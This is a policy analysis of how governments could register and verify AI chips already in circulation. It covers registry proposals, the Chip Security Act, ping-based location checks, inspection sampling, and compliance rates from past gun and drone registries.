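The falling share is good news for a government worried about a rival taking the lead, because a fixed pool of old chips falls further behind what frontier developers need each year. OpenAI's computing capacity, for example, has been growing about fourfold annually, according to Epoch AI.

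If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, owners have to retire chips faster than algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that the MIRI draft assumes, a stock that loses 20% of its chips annually could still do 2.4 times as much each year as the year before, or about 14 times as much after three years. To keep the stock's usefulness constant, owners would have to retire two-thirds of the remaining chips every year, while failures remove about 1%.

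The V100s' poor results with the larger model suggest that new algorithms may not suit old hardware. The A100 has held up much better. In the same test, eight A100s produced 43% as much text as eight H100s, although their nominal speed is only 32% as high. H100e figures may therefore understate how useful the A100s still in circulation are for running models.

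## How would a registry of chips already sold work?

The maker of a new chip can register it before it leaves the factory, but officials have to trace a chip sold in 2023 through old sales records or get its current owner to report it.

Researchers have published at least three proposals for registering chips. In a 2023 CNAS paper on smuggling, Fist and Grunewald suggested a registry of exported chips. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, published in 2024 by the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed that makers register high-end AI chips and that later transfers have to be reported. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to list their clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips and require an updated list every 90 days. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of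 some chips abroad.

### Which chips count

The proposals differ on how many chips an owner can have without reporting them. CNAS suggested that its program could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, so a laboratory buying a single server would not have to report it. The MIRI draft instead bases its limit on the total computing power in one place, and sets it at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

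These two rules can give opposite results. Eight Nvidia B300s equal about 20 H100e, so they would be exempt under the CNAS rule but over the MIRI limit. A cluster of 120 old V100s equals only about 15 H100e, so it would be under the MIRI limit but far over the CNAS limit of eight chips. A limit based on computing power is closer to what regulators care about, but owners would need an official conversion table covering every old model.

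Any exemption for small purchases gives people a reason to split their orders. CNAS noted that an existing US export rule forbids splitting orders to get around a limit, but that smugglers could ignore it. Somebody collecting 10,000 chips, the quantity CNAS wanted to detect, would need 1,250 purchases of eight. Investigators might notice so many purchases in a small market but not in a large one, which is probably why CNAS would keep the exemption only while small purchases remained a small part of the market.

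### Who reports

Collecting data from makers involves the fewest companies. Convergence Analysis pointed out that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could start with two or three firms. Convergence Analysis gave less weight to companies that design chips for their own data centers and mostly sell access to the chips. A registry of chips already in use would also need to include the largest of these companies, Google and Amazon, which would be easy to add because both still hold most of the chips they designed.

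Makers' records become outdated when a chip is resold, so CNAS would have owners report as well. Many owners keep their servers in someone else's building, and CNAS would make the owner responsible for arranging inspections with whoever has physical access. A government could also require data center operators to report every chip on their premises. This would reveal chips that their owners hadn't reported, but an operator may not know what is inside a customer's locked cabinets.

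Reports from both makers and owners would be more useful than either alone. If makers handed over the serial numbers of all the chips they had shipped and owners declared the chips they held, officials could look for the chips nobody had declared, though some of those would be scrap. Without the makers' list, officials couldn't tell whether owners had declared all their chips or only half of them.

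Nvidia already keeps a record like this for some customers. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips, and the records feed into Commerce Department audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that Nvidia will make it mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The GPUs it covers are only about 1% of the accelerators Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

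Nvidia has strong leverage to enforce the registration requirement on neoclouds, because they want more chips. It now asks them for lists of their customers before it allocates any, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). An owner who bought second-hand servers and doesn't plan to order new ones has much less reason to cooperate.

### One server's record

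Suppose a cloud company in Ohio bought a server with eight H100s in 2023, and Congress later required owners to register the chips they already had. The record might develop like this:

| Event | Who reports | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Registration opens | Owner, with sales records from Nvidia and the server maker | Eight serial numbers, the owner's name and the building's address |
| One chip fails under warranty | Owner and repairer | The failed chip moves to the repairer's account, and its replacement joins the server |
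| The company sells the server to a broker | Both parties | The broker becomes responsible for all eight chips |
| The broker sells it to a university | Both parties | New owner and address |
| The university retires it | University, recycler and dealer | Six entries close with proof of destruction, and two working chips move to a dealer's account |

The registry has to list chips individually because repairs and resales separate them from their original server. If it recorded only "one server with eight chips," it would lose track of any chip that failed and was removed in a repair, and of any chips that outlasted the rest.

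Both the seller and the buyer need to report each sale. If only sellers reported, an owner could name an invented buyer and have no further responsibility for the chips. If the buyer also has to confirm, an unconfirmed sale stays under the seller's name, which gives the seller a reason to press the buyer to confirm. Requiring both reports does not help when the seller's staff and the buyer collude. Reports of lost chips also need follow-up, or reporting a chip as lost becomes the easiest way to remove it from the record.

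Officials also have to decide whether to record who uses a chip. A cloud company might rent the same server to several customers in a day, so a registry that named each one would need constant updates and would collect far more private information. Recording only the owner and operator is simpler, but would not show that OpenAI, for example, was using chips that Microsoft owned.

Most existing proposals would leave out this server. CNAS's registry covers exports, and the server never left Ohio. Its eight H100e are below the MIRI limit, unless the company keeps more chips in the same place. The Chip Security Act would not direct officials to cover chips in the United States. Under Convergence Analysis's plan, the server would probably first enter the registry when the company sold it to the broker.

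The proposals differ on penalties. If an owner failed to produce a chip for inspection, CNAS would have officials investigate the owner and any previous owners, check the premises and possibly block the owner from buying more controlled chips. Convergence Analysis suggested that the United States could threaten to cut foreign companies off from American supply chains, including future AI chips. Like Nvidia's requirements, these threats work best on companies that expect to keep buying.

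### Who can see the data

A full registry would contain information that companies normally keep secret. A cloud company's rivals could work out its capacity from the number and type of its chips, and a chipmaker's rivals could see who its customers were.

Thieves could also use the addresses. At the March 2026 second-hand price of $18,500 each, eight H100s were worth about $148,000. A foreign intelligence agency might want the list to plan espionage or sabotage. The locations of the largest data centers are mostly public, so a leak would reveal more about smaller sites, which may have less security. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their treaty could leak sensitive information, but they think the danger from unrestricted AI development is greater.

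Access rules could limit the damage. The registry could store addresses separately from serial numbers, for example, and give inspectors only the entries they were checking. The version of the Chip Security Act in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would apply the confidentiality rules of existing export law. It would also require the Commerce Department to ask for public comment on how companies should share information securely, and to propose ways of applying the rules in countries with strict data privacy laws. None of this would prevent someone from breaking into the government's computers, so the safest approach is to collect no more than officials need.

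Objections to surveillance are harder to answer. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object if the United States required companies abroad to report their transactions with one another. US law had no precedent for this, so the government would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. However, a July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act on the House Rules Committee's website argued that tracking could benefit partner countries by making export controls more flexible and allowing more of them to receive larger shipments.

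Convergence Analysis argued that a registry would not reduce innovation, because it would not restrict anyone's use of chips. But the group presented the registry as groundwork for later rules, such as limits on how much computing power an organization could have. An owner who fears those limits has a reason not to register, even if the registry itself is harmless. Supporters could address this fear only by promising to restrict how officials use the data, and a later government could break that promise.

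### What it would cost

CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot with the registry and some inspections by existing staff could cost less than $1 million. A permanent program with its own inspectors would cost about $11 million a year, most of it for 33 staff. The registry would collect its data through a reporting condition on export licenses. That would work for future exports, but officials would need another way to get records for chips already abroad, which CNAS estimated at about 1 million at the time.

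The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. That would pay for ten employees to write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The cost is roughly $2.4 million a year, less than a quarter of the cost of CNAS's program, so it would not pay for inspections on the scale CNAS had in mind.

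The budget office also found that companies' costs would stay below $214 million, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. Its estimate covers only the duty to provide information on request, and the office thinks companies have that information readily available. The estimate excludes the cost of meeting new conditions on export licenses, because US law does not count those conditions as mandates. It therefore offers little reassurance to a chipmaker worried about the cost of adding tracking to its products.

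### The Chip Security Act

The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them to a restricted country. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argues that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military.

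A security mechanism can be an inspection or a company's attestation that all its chips are accounted for. Under Huizenga's June text, a company that attests must keep secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The text would not direct Commerce to require either hardware changes for location checks or features, such as kill switches, that could interfere with how a chip works.

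The committee gave the Commerce Department much more time than the original bill did. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Require security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Set up reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
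| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory, if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until about the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects industry pressure caused the delays and wants the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines.

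Representative Bill Huizenga's June amendment loosened the requirements further. The committee version required Commerce to verify chips "to the maximum extent practicable," while the June text made the duty depend on what Commerce recommends in a report due 210 days after enactment. The amendment also made reports of possible diversion optional instead of mandatory. Commerce could waive any requirement if it decided the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security and met a further test involving competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

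### Would the act cover chips already abroad?

The main requirement applies when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Under US export law, a transfer within a country means a change in the chip's user or use. The requirement would not apply to a chip that stays with the same company for the same purpose, wherever it was.

If the example server had gone to Malaysia instead of Ohio in 2024, it would not need a security mechanism as long as it stayed in its original data center. If its owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the sale would count as a transfer, for which an audit might be enough.

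A separate power in the June text might reach further, because it would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been exported," which seems to include past exports. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but its power to demand information for that record covers people involved with chips "being exported," reexported or transferred. On this reading, Commerce could list the Malaysian server but might not be able to make its owner report it. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating in the final text that the reporting duty covers earlier exports.

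Commerce also wouldn't have to keep the record. Rehman thinks Congress should make it mandatory, because the record would help with export enforcement now and with checking compliance with an international treaty later. Violating the act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Those penalties would be of little help if Commerce decided not to keep a record.

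By Epoch AI's figures, even a mandatory record of exports would cover only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022. The rest is in the United States or China, and American officials are unlikely to be able to inspect chips in China. Covering American data centers would require another law or regulation, such as the reporting rule for large computing clusters that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

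### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Lawmakers had begun moving to add it and two other chip bills by July. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains that month (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

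House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three chip bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. At a hearing of Scott's committee that day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

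As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the deadlines and powers could still change. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the act is likely to become law.

### Other measures that affect existing hardware

The other two bills are mainly about future sales, and as Faisal describes them, neither would create a registry of AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, which could affect chips already installed there. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment for making chips and require American permission to service some machines already in China.

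A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, already applies to chips in use. Data centers outside the United States need a license if they provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal. Commerce calculates the points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply. License applications could give officials information about some existing chips, but only at sites that serve Chinese customers on this scale and disclose it.

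## How could anyone check that a registry is complete and true?

A registry can contain a false entry, such as a chip listed in Malaysia that somebody has moved to China, or it can lack an entry because the owner never declared the chip. Officials can find false entries by checking the chips on the list, but they need information from outside the list to find missing ones.

| Method | False entry | Missing entry |
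|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's replies | Yes, if the chip is online and its secret key is safe | No |
| Inspecting a random sample of entries | Yes | Only by chance, in a building already on the list |
| Comparing makers' sales with declarations | Rarely | Yes, if the maker recorded the sale |
| Inspecting a suspicious building | Yes | Yes, if it is the right building |
| Power records | Rarely | Large clusters only, as a reason to inspect |
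| Informants | Yes | Yes |

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed replies to trusted "landmark" servers at known addresses. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS registry proposal, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the delay lets officials rule out places too far away for the signal to have reached. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

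*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. Each millisecond of delay therefore adds 150 kilometers.

Suppose the registry lists a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 25 kilometers away. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the landmark. Officials can then rule out China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through glass fiber, which slows light by a third. If the reply had taken 15 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,250 kilometers, and the chip could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a congested network. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

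An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A distant chip can therefore seem close only if something near the landmark answers in its place, and the signature prevents this as long as the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Johor to answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which don't show that it could tell apart millions of chips of the same model.

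### Pings against inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has compared five ways of checking where exported chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

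Under the study's criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise said in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four. The other methods aren't secure enough, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is plausible, because a server can repeat a ping every day for almost nothing, while each inspection takes staff time and often a trip abroad. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would probably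 cost less than $1 million. CNAS's program of registration and inspections would cost about $11 million a year. The two estimates cover different work, so they are only roughly comparable.

The ten million scenarios all come from one model, so any mistake in its structure would affect every one of them. The result is also about diverted chips, meaning chips that left an approved location. An inspector walking through a building might notice an undeclared rack, which pings could never reveal. CSET itself recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

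Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests a similar sequence, with pings first and a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner can stage the scene or generate the whole feed with AI.

### Which chips already sold can answer

Many recent chips could probably support location verification without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the communication hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

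Nvidia's own free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, does less than that. It works with Hopper chips such as the H100, with Blackwells and with the newer Vera Rubin generation. But Nvidia supports attestation, signed proof of a chip's identity and firmware state, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The list of supported chips doesn't include the older A100 and V100, or other companies' chips such as Google's TPUs.

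By late 2025, Nvidia had shipped roughly 3 million Blackwells outside China, less than a fifth of all the accelerators sold worldwide. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit for Hoppers is in Nvidia's software and that Nvidia might be able to remove it. For A100s and anything older, it is safer to assume that inspection will be needed.

Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses communication delays to assess location, but Nvidia's technical introduction describes health data and identity checks and doesn't mention timing. By that description, Fleet Intelligence is closest to an inventory management tool, a category CSET considers insufficiently secure.

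Nvidia has been cautious in public about what it could do. Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible but never put anything in writing. The company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia also would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

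### Chips that stay silent

Owners install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* gives a one-line command for removing it. Nvidia originally presented the tool as opt-in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't said when its new requirement for foreign cloud companies starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

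An owner can also keep chips off the internet, so that they never answer a ping, and still use them to train models. Training requires fast connections among the chips in a cluster but no connection to the outside world, and staff can carry data in and finished models out on storage drives.

A chip's failure to respond is hard to interpret, because broken chips and chips in storage don't respond either. Avellar lists shipping and warehousing as blind spots of the method. If officials had treated every unresponsive chip as missing at the end of 2025, CoreWeave's unpowered chips alone would have caused about 79,000 false alarms.

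A regulator could design a new chip to stop working if it missed its checks. If a chip already sold missed a check, officials would have to follow up with the owner, for example by setting a deadline for an explanation and then sending an inspector. That works only for registered chips, because officials wouldn't notice a missed check from a chip that isn't on the registry.

### Objections to tracking

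Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location pings would look the same in either case. This is a good objection to treating location as evidence of how a chip is used, but it applies less to a registry that records only owners and addresses. The claim about scale is harder to judge, because Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but their owners chose to install it.

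Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid News. Light covers 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer than that. A ping can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it can't confirm a street address or reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. Parts of Johor are so close to Singapore that a ping might not show which country a chip is in.

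Supporters concede that a well-resourced adversary could defeat the check. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect system would give officials early warning of suspicious activity, and Avellar considers a method worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much it would deter is "unknowable."

This reply is convincing for export enforcement, which can tolerate a few missing chips. It is much weaker for a treaty to halt AI development, because the governments most likely to cheat would have physical access to the chips and engineers who could extract the keys.

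Nvidia has publicly objected that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or similar feature. That should reassure owners who fear a remote shutdown. But there could still be bugs, and software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another target.

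### How many entries to inspect

Inspectors can't visit 19 million chips, but a random sample can show whether false entries are common. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, the chance of missing them all must be 5% or less.

| Share of entries that are false | Random checks needed |
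|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers barely change with the size of the registry, as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a small sample is enough even for a large registry. But 1% of a registry with 19 million entries is 190,000 chips, 19 times the 10,000 smuggled chips that CNAS wanted its inspections to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 false entries in a registry that size, inspectors would need about 5,700 checks.

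The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognizes a false entry. Owners can pass an audit by showing replica servers that don't work while the real chips are somewhere else, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. If inspectors recognized only half of the false entries they checked, they would need 598 checks instead of 299. Switching on each server and having every chip run a test computation would expose a replica that doesn't work.

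Sampling evenly also concentrates checks on the owners least likely to hide anything. If inspectors spread 299 checks in proportion to computing power, about 212 would go to the five hyperscalers and only about 37 to owners Epoch AI does not name, who hold an eighth of the world's capacity. To be as confident about this last group as about the whole registry, inspectors would need a separate sample of 299 of its registered chips.

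Surprise matters as much as the number of visits. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. With a fixed schedule, an owner whose chips are in China could also borrow someone else's servers for the day to show the auditors. If inspectors instead visited a random tenth of sites each year without warning, an owner would have a 27% chance of at least one visit in three years and would not know when to borrow the servers.

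These visits require staff, and Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not fully close the gap. One proposal is for the bureau to accredit private auditors.

### Looking beyond the list

Even if inspectors find no errors in 299 checks, they learn nothing about chips that nobody declared, because they choose what to check from the registry. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and owners accurately declare 600,000 of them. Inspectors could check every entry without finding a mistake, and 40% of the country's chips would still be missing from the registry.

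Makers' shipment records would reveal some of the chips missing from the registry. Officials could also check the registry against a separate sample, such as chips sent for repair. If repair shops reported the serial numbers of 200 chips and 20 were not registered, that would suggest about 10% of the chips sent for repair were undeclared. The share among all chips would probably be higher, since people hiding chips have good reason not to send them for repair.

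To search a building that isn't on the list, officials need a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit based on suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its member states request one, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Openly accusing another government is a serious step, so states may not request an inspection without strong evidence about a particular site.

Electricity records can help check a registry for large clusters of missing chips, but are less useful for small ones. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s need roughly 12.5 megawatts before cooling, and a power company would know about a customer that size. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, as much as two or three home car chargers, and would add only 0.02% to the load of a 100-megawatt data center. Power records also don't show whether the electricity is running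 AI chips or other computers, so an inspector still has to look inside.

Informants can reveal clusters of any size, but they are more likely to reveal large ones because more people know about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses industry tips and voluntary disclosures to find diverted chips, according to Tavenner's interview. For example, if 50 people know about a hidden cluster and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64%. If only three people know, the chance is 6%. Rewards and legal protection could raise these odds. But the staff of a secret military site might all keep quiet for the same reasons, in which case a larger staff would do little to raise the chance of a report.

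## How many owners comply when told to register what they already own?

Governments have often told people to register things they already owned. The share of owners who complied seems to have ranged from a few percent to nearly all.

The compliance rate is the number of items registered divided by the number the rule covered. Officials know exactly how many items were registered, but they usually have to estimate how many the rule covered, because a government that already knew who owned what would have had less need for a registry.

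Officials can therefore raise the compliance rate without registering anything more, by lowering their estimate of the total. A Canadian minister accused an earlier government of doing this with rifles and shotguns, in remarks published by the parliamentary records site openparliament.ca. The minister opposed the registry and so had a reason to make the charge, but a lower estimate does produce a higher rate. One million registered guns would be 7% of 14 million and 50% of 2 million.

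Most of the evidence on individuals comes from guns and drones. The rates for New Zealand and Illinois are shares of owners. The drone rate is the number of registrations divided by the estimated number of drones, though most registrations can cover several drones. The other rates are shares of items.

| Goods | Deadline | Penalty | Registered | Estimated total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons, New York | April 2014 | Misdemeanor | 44,485 | 1 million | 4% |
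| Assault weapons, Connecticut | December 2013 | Felony | 50,000 | 115,000 to 372,000 | 13% to 43% |
| Assault weapons, Illinois | January 2024 | Misdemeanor, then felony | 29,357 owners | 480,000 owners | 6% |
| Hobby drones, United States | February 2016 | Fine or jail | 670,000 registrations (January 2017) | 1.9 million drones | 35% or more |
| Guns, New Zealand | Mid-2028 | Loss of license | 138,115 owners | 219,955 owners | 63% so far |
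| Guns, Canada | January 2003 | Up to 10 years in prison | 5.9 million | 7.9 million | 75% |
| Guns bought since May 2019, Brazil | May 2023 | Seizure | 939,154 | 970,000 to 1.07 million | 88% to 97% |

### Assault weapons in three American states

New York and Connecticut banned sales of many semi-automatic rifles after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012. Owners could keep the rifles they already had if they registered them. Illinois passed a similar law in January 2023.

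In New York, 23,847 owners registered 44,485 weapons, according to records reported by The Trace (2015). The state police released the number only after a court ordered them to, according to GBH (2015). The estimated total is much less reliable. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, a gun industry trade group, estimated one million, which The Trace gives as the number of owners and the Associated Press (2014) gives as the number of guns. Compliance was about 4% if the estimate refers to guns and 2% if it refers to owners.

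The Associated Press reported that some New Yorkers removed pistol grips and other features so that their rifles no longer met the legal definition of an assault weapon. Those owners obeyed the law, but an estimate based on past sales still counts their guns as unregistered.

*Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) gives two estimates of how many guns Connecticut's registration law covered. The state had run 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998, and about a quarter of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, the most common type the law covered. That suggests 115,000 guns. The trade group had estimated that there were 372,000 rifles with high-capacity magazines in the state, most of which the law probably covered. The police received about 50,000 applications, including 2,100 incomplete ones, so compliance was 43% on the first estimate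 and 13% on the second.

Neither estimate subtracts rifles that owners had sold out of state or handed in. Haar thinks these rifles are very unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Connecticut could have looked for owners who had not registered by comparing its background checks with its new registry. Mike Lawlor, the state's top criminal justice official, told Haar that officials might send letters but would not search aggressively. He told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state knew no more about unregistered guns than about illegal drugs, and that a complete registry had never been the goal.

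In Illinois, 29,357 people registered 68,992 guns before the deadline, according to The Center Square's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*. The 1.2% in the title is a share of everyone with a gun license, including people who own only a hunting rifle, though it is often quoted as the compliance rate. WBEZ (2024), a Chicago public radio station, cites a national poll in which 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15. If that held in Illinois, about 480,000 people should have registered, and 6% of them did.

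Other guesses give very different results. One gun dealer told WBEZ (2024) that he would be amazed if the state had fewer than 10 million guns covered by the law. With 10 million, compliance would be below 1%. Gun sellers also thought that tens of thousands of owners had missed the deadline. If 50,000 missed it, compliance was 37%.

Illinois also made registration difficult. The state police opened the website only three months before the deadline and adopted the final rules two weeks after it. More than 80 county sheriffs said they wouldn't enforce the law. In White County, where over 4,300 people had gun licenses and the sheriff considered the law unconstitutional, 23 people registered.

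### Canada, New Zealand and Brazil

Canada did much better with a registry that covered every gun in the country. It had 5,893,447 registered guns on January 4, 2003, three days after the deadline, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca. The Christian Science Monitor's *Canadians defy stereotype and break gun-control rules* reports that an independent panel had estimated the total number of guns at 7.9 million. By the end of a grace period that June, about one in five rifles and shotguns was still unregistered, according to a newspaper summary in *1.6 Million Shun Gun Registry* (2003), published by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the US National Rifle Association.

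Fear of prison can't explain much of this, because the authorities weren't prosecuting anyone. The Monitor reports that Oscar Lacombe, a 70-year-old veteran, went to the Edmonton police hoping to be the first person charged, and they told him to go home.

The registry is better known for its cost. The whole firearms program, which also licensed owners, had cost a net C$946 million by March 2005, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). A replacement computer system was expected to cost at least C$90 million, partly because work began before the government had settled the rules.

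Canada also gave up some accuracy to get more registrations. Officials accepted incomplete descriptions before the deadline and planned to correct them when guns changed hands. When they later checked almost 142,000 guns at resale, they had to correct the make of 12% and the serial number of 3%. A registry that identifies chips by serial number would need to keep serial number errors rare, because one wrong digit creates a false entry and leaves the real chip out of the registry.

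New Zealand started its firearms registry in June 2023 and gave gun license holders five years to join. They must register sooner if they renew their license, move house, or buy or sell a gun. By June 2026, 63% had registered, with 683,435 guns between them, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). Most of the other 37% don't have to register yet.

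This is one of the few registries with a reliable total of owners, because the number of license holders is known. The number of guns is still uncertain. The police expect 1.1 million by mid-2028, assuming the remaining owners have as many guns each as those who have already registered.

An owner who ignores the registry can lose the license needed to keep any guns. The Firearms Safety Authority (2025), which ran the registry, reported that 99% of people who registered after one of these events did so on time. That figure leaves out anyone who never registered, so it overstates compliance. But only 28 people had lost their licenses at least partly over the registry, which suggests that refusal was rare among the owners officials had followed up.

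In June 2025 the government made buying ammunition another event that triggers registration. The share of owners who had registered was growing by about 1.6 percentage points a month before the change and has grown by about 2 a month since. The change probably helped, although some growth would have come anyway as more licenses reached their renewal dates.

In New Zealand, about a third of registered guns also needed manual corrections to their records, and 1.7% were duplicates, according to the Firearms Safety Authority. Sometimes a gun's owner and the friend storing it both registered it. The same could happen with a server that one company owns and another houses. The Authority says the registry cost NZ$10.4 million to set up, or about NZ$15 for each gun registered so far, excluding running costs.

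Brazil's gun re-registration is the closest parallel to re-registering chips from a manufacturer's list. In January 2023 the new government ordered owners to register with the Federal Police any guns bought since May 2019, even if the guns were already on another official list (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023). Most of these guns belonged to sport shooters, hunters and collectors, whose records the army kept.

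Brazilian gun owners had filed only about 68,000 applications when Congresso em Foco, a news site, reported that many were waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on the decree requiring registration. By late March the police had registered 824,064 guns, or 107% of the 772,000 that Congresso em Foco reported were on the army's list.

A rate above 100% means the list was incomplete. The army then added nearly 200,000 guns to it, according to Latin Times, and two research groups thought the official figure was still about 100,000 too low. The final count of 939,154 was about 97% of the army's revised list, or 88% if the research groups were right. Both rates are approximate because some of the newly registered guns were not on the army's list.

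### Drones

The Federal Aviation Administration began registering hobby drones in December 2015, for a $5 fee. The pilots' association AOPA reported in *Drone deadline arrives* that 342,000 owners had signed up by February 16, 2016, three days before the deadline. The following January, Fortune (2017) reported more than 670,000 registrations.

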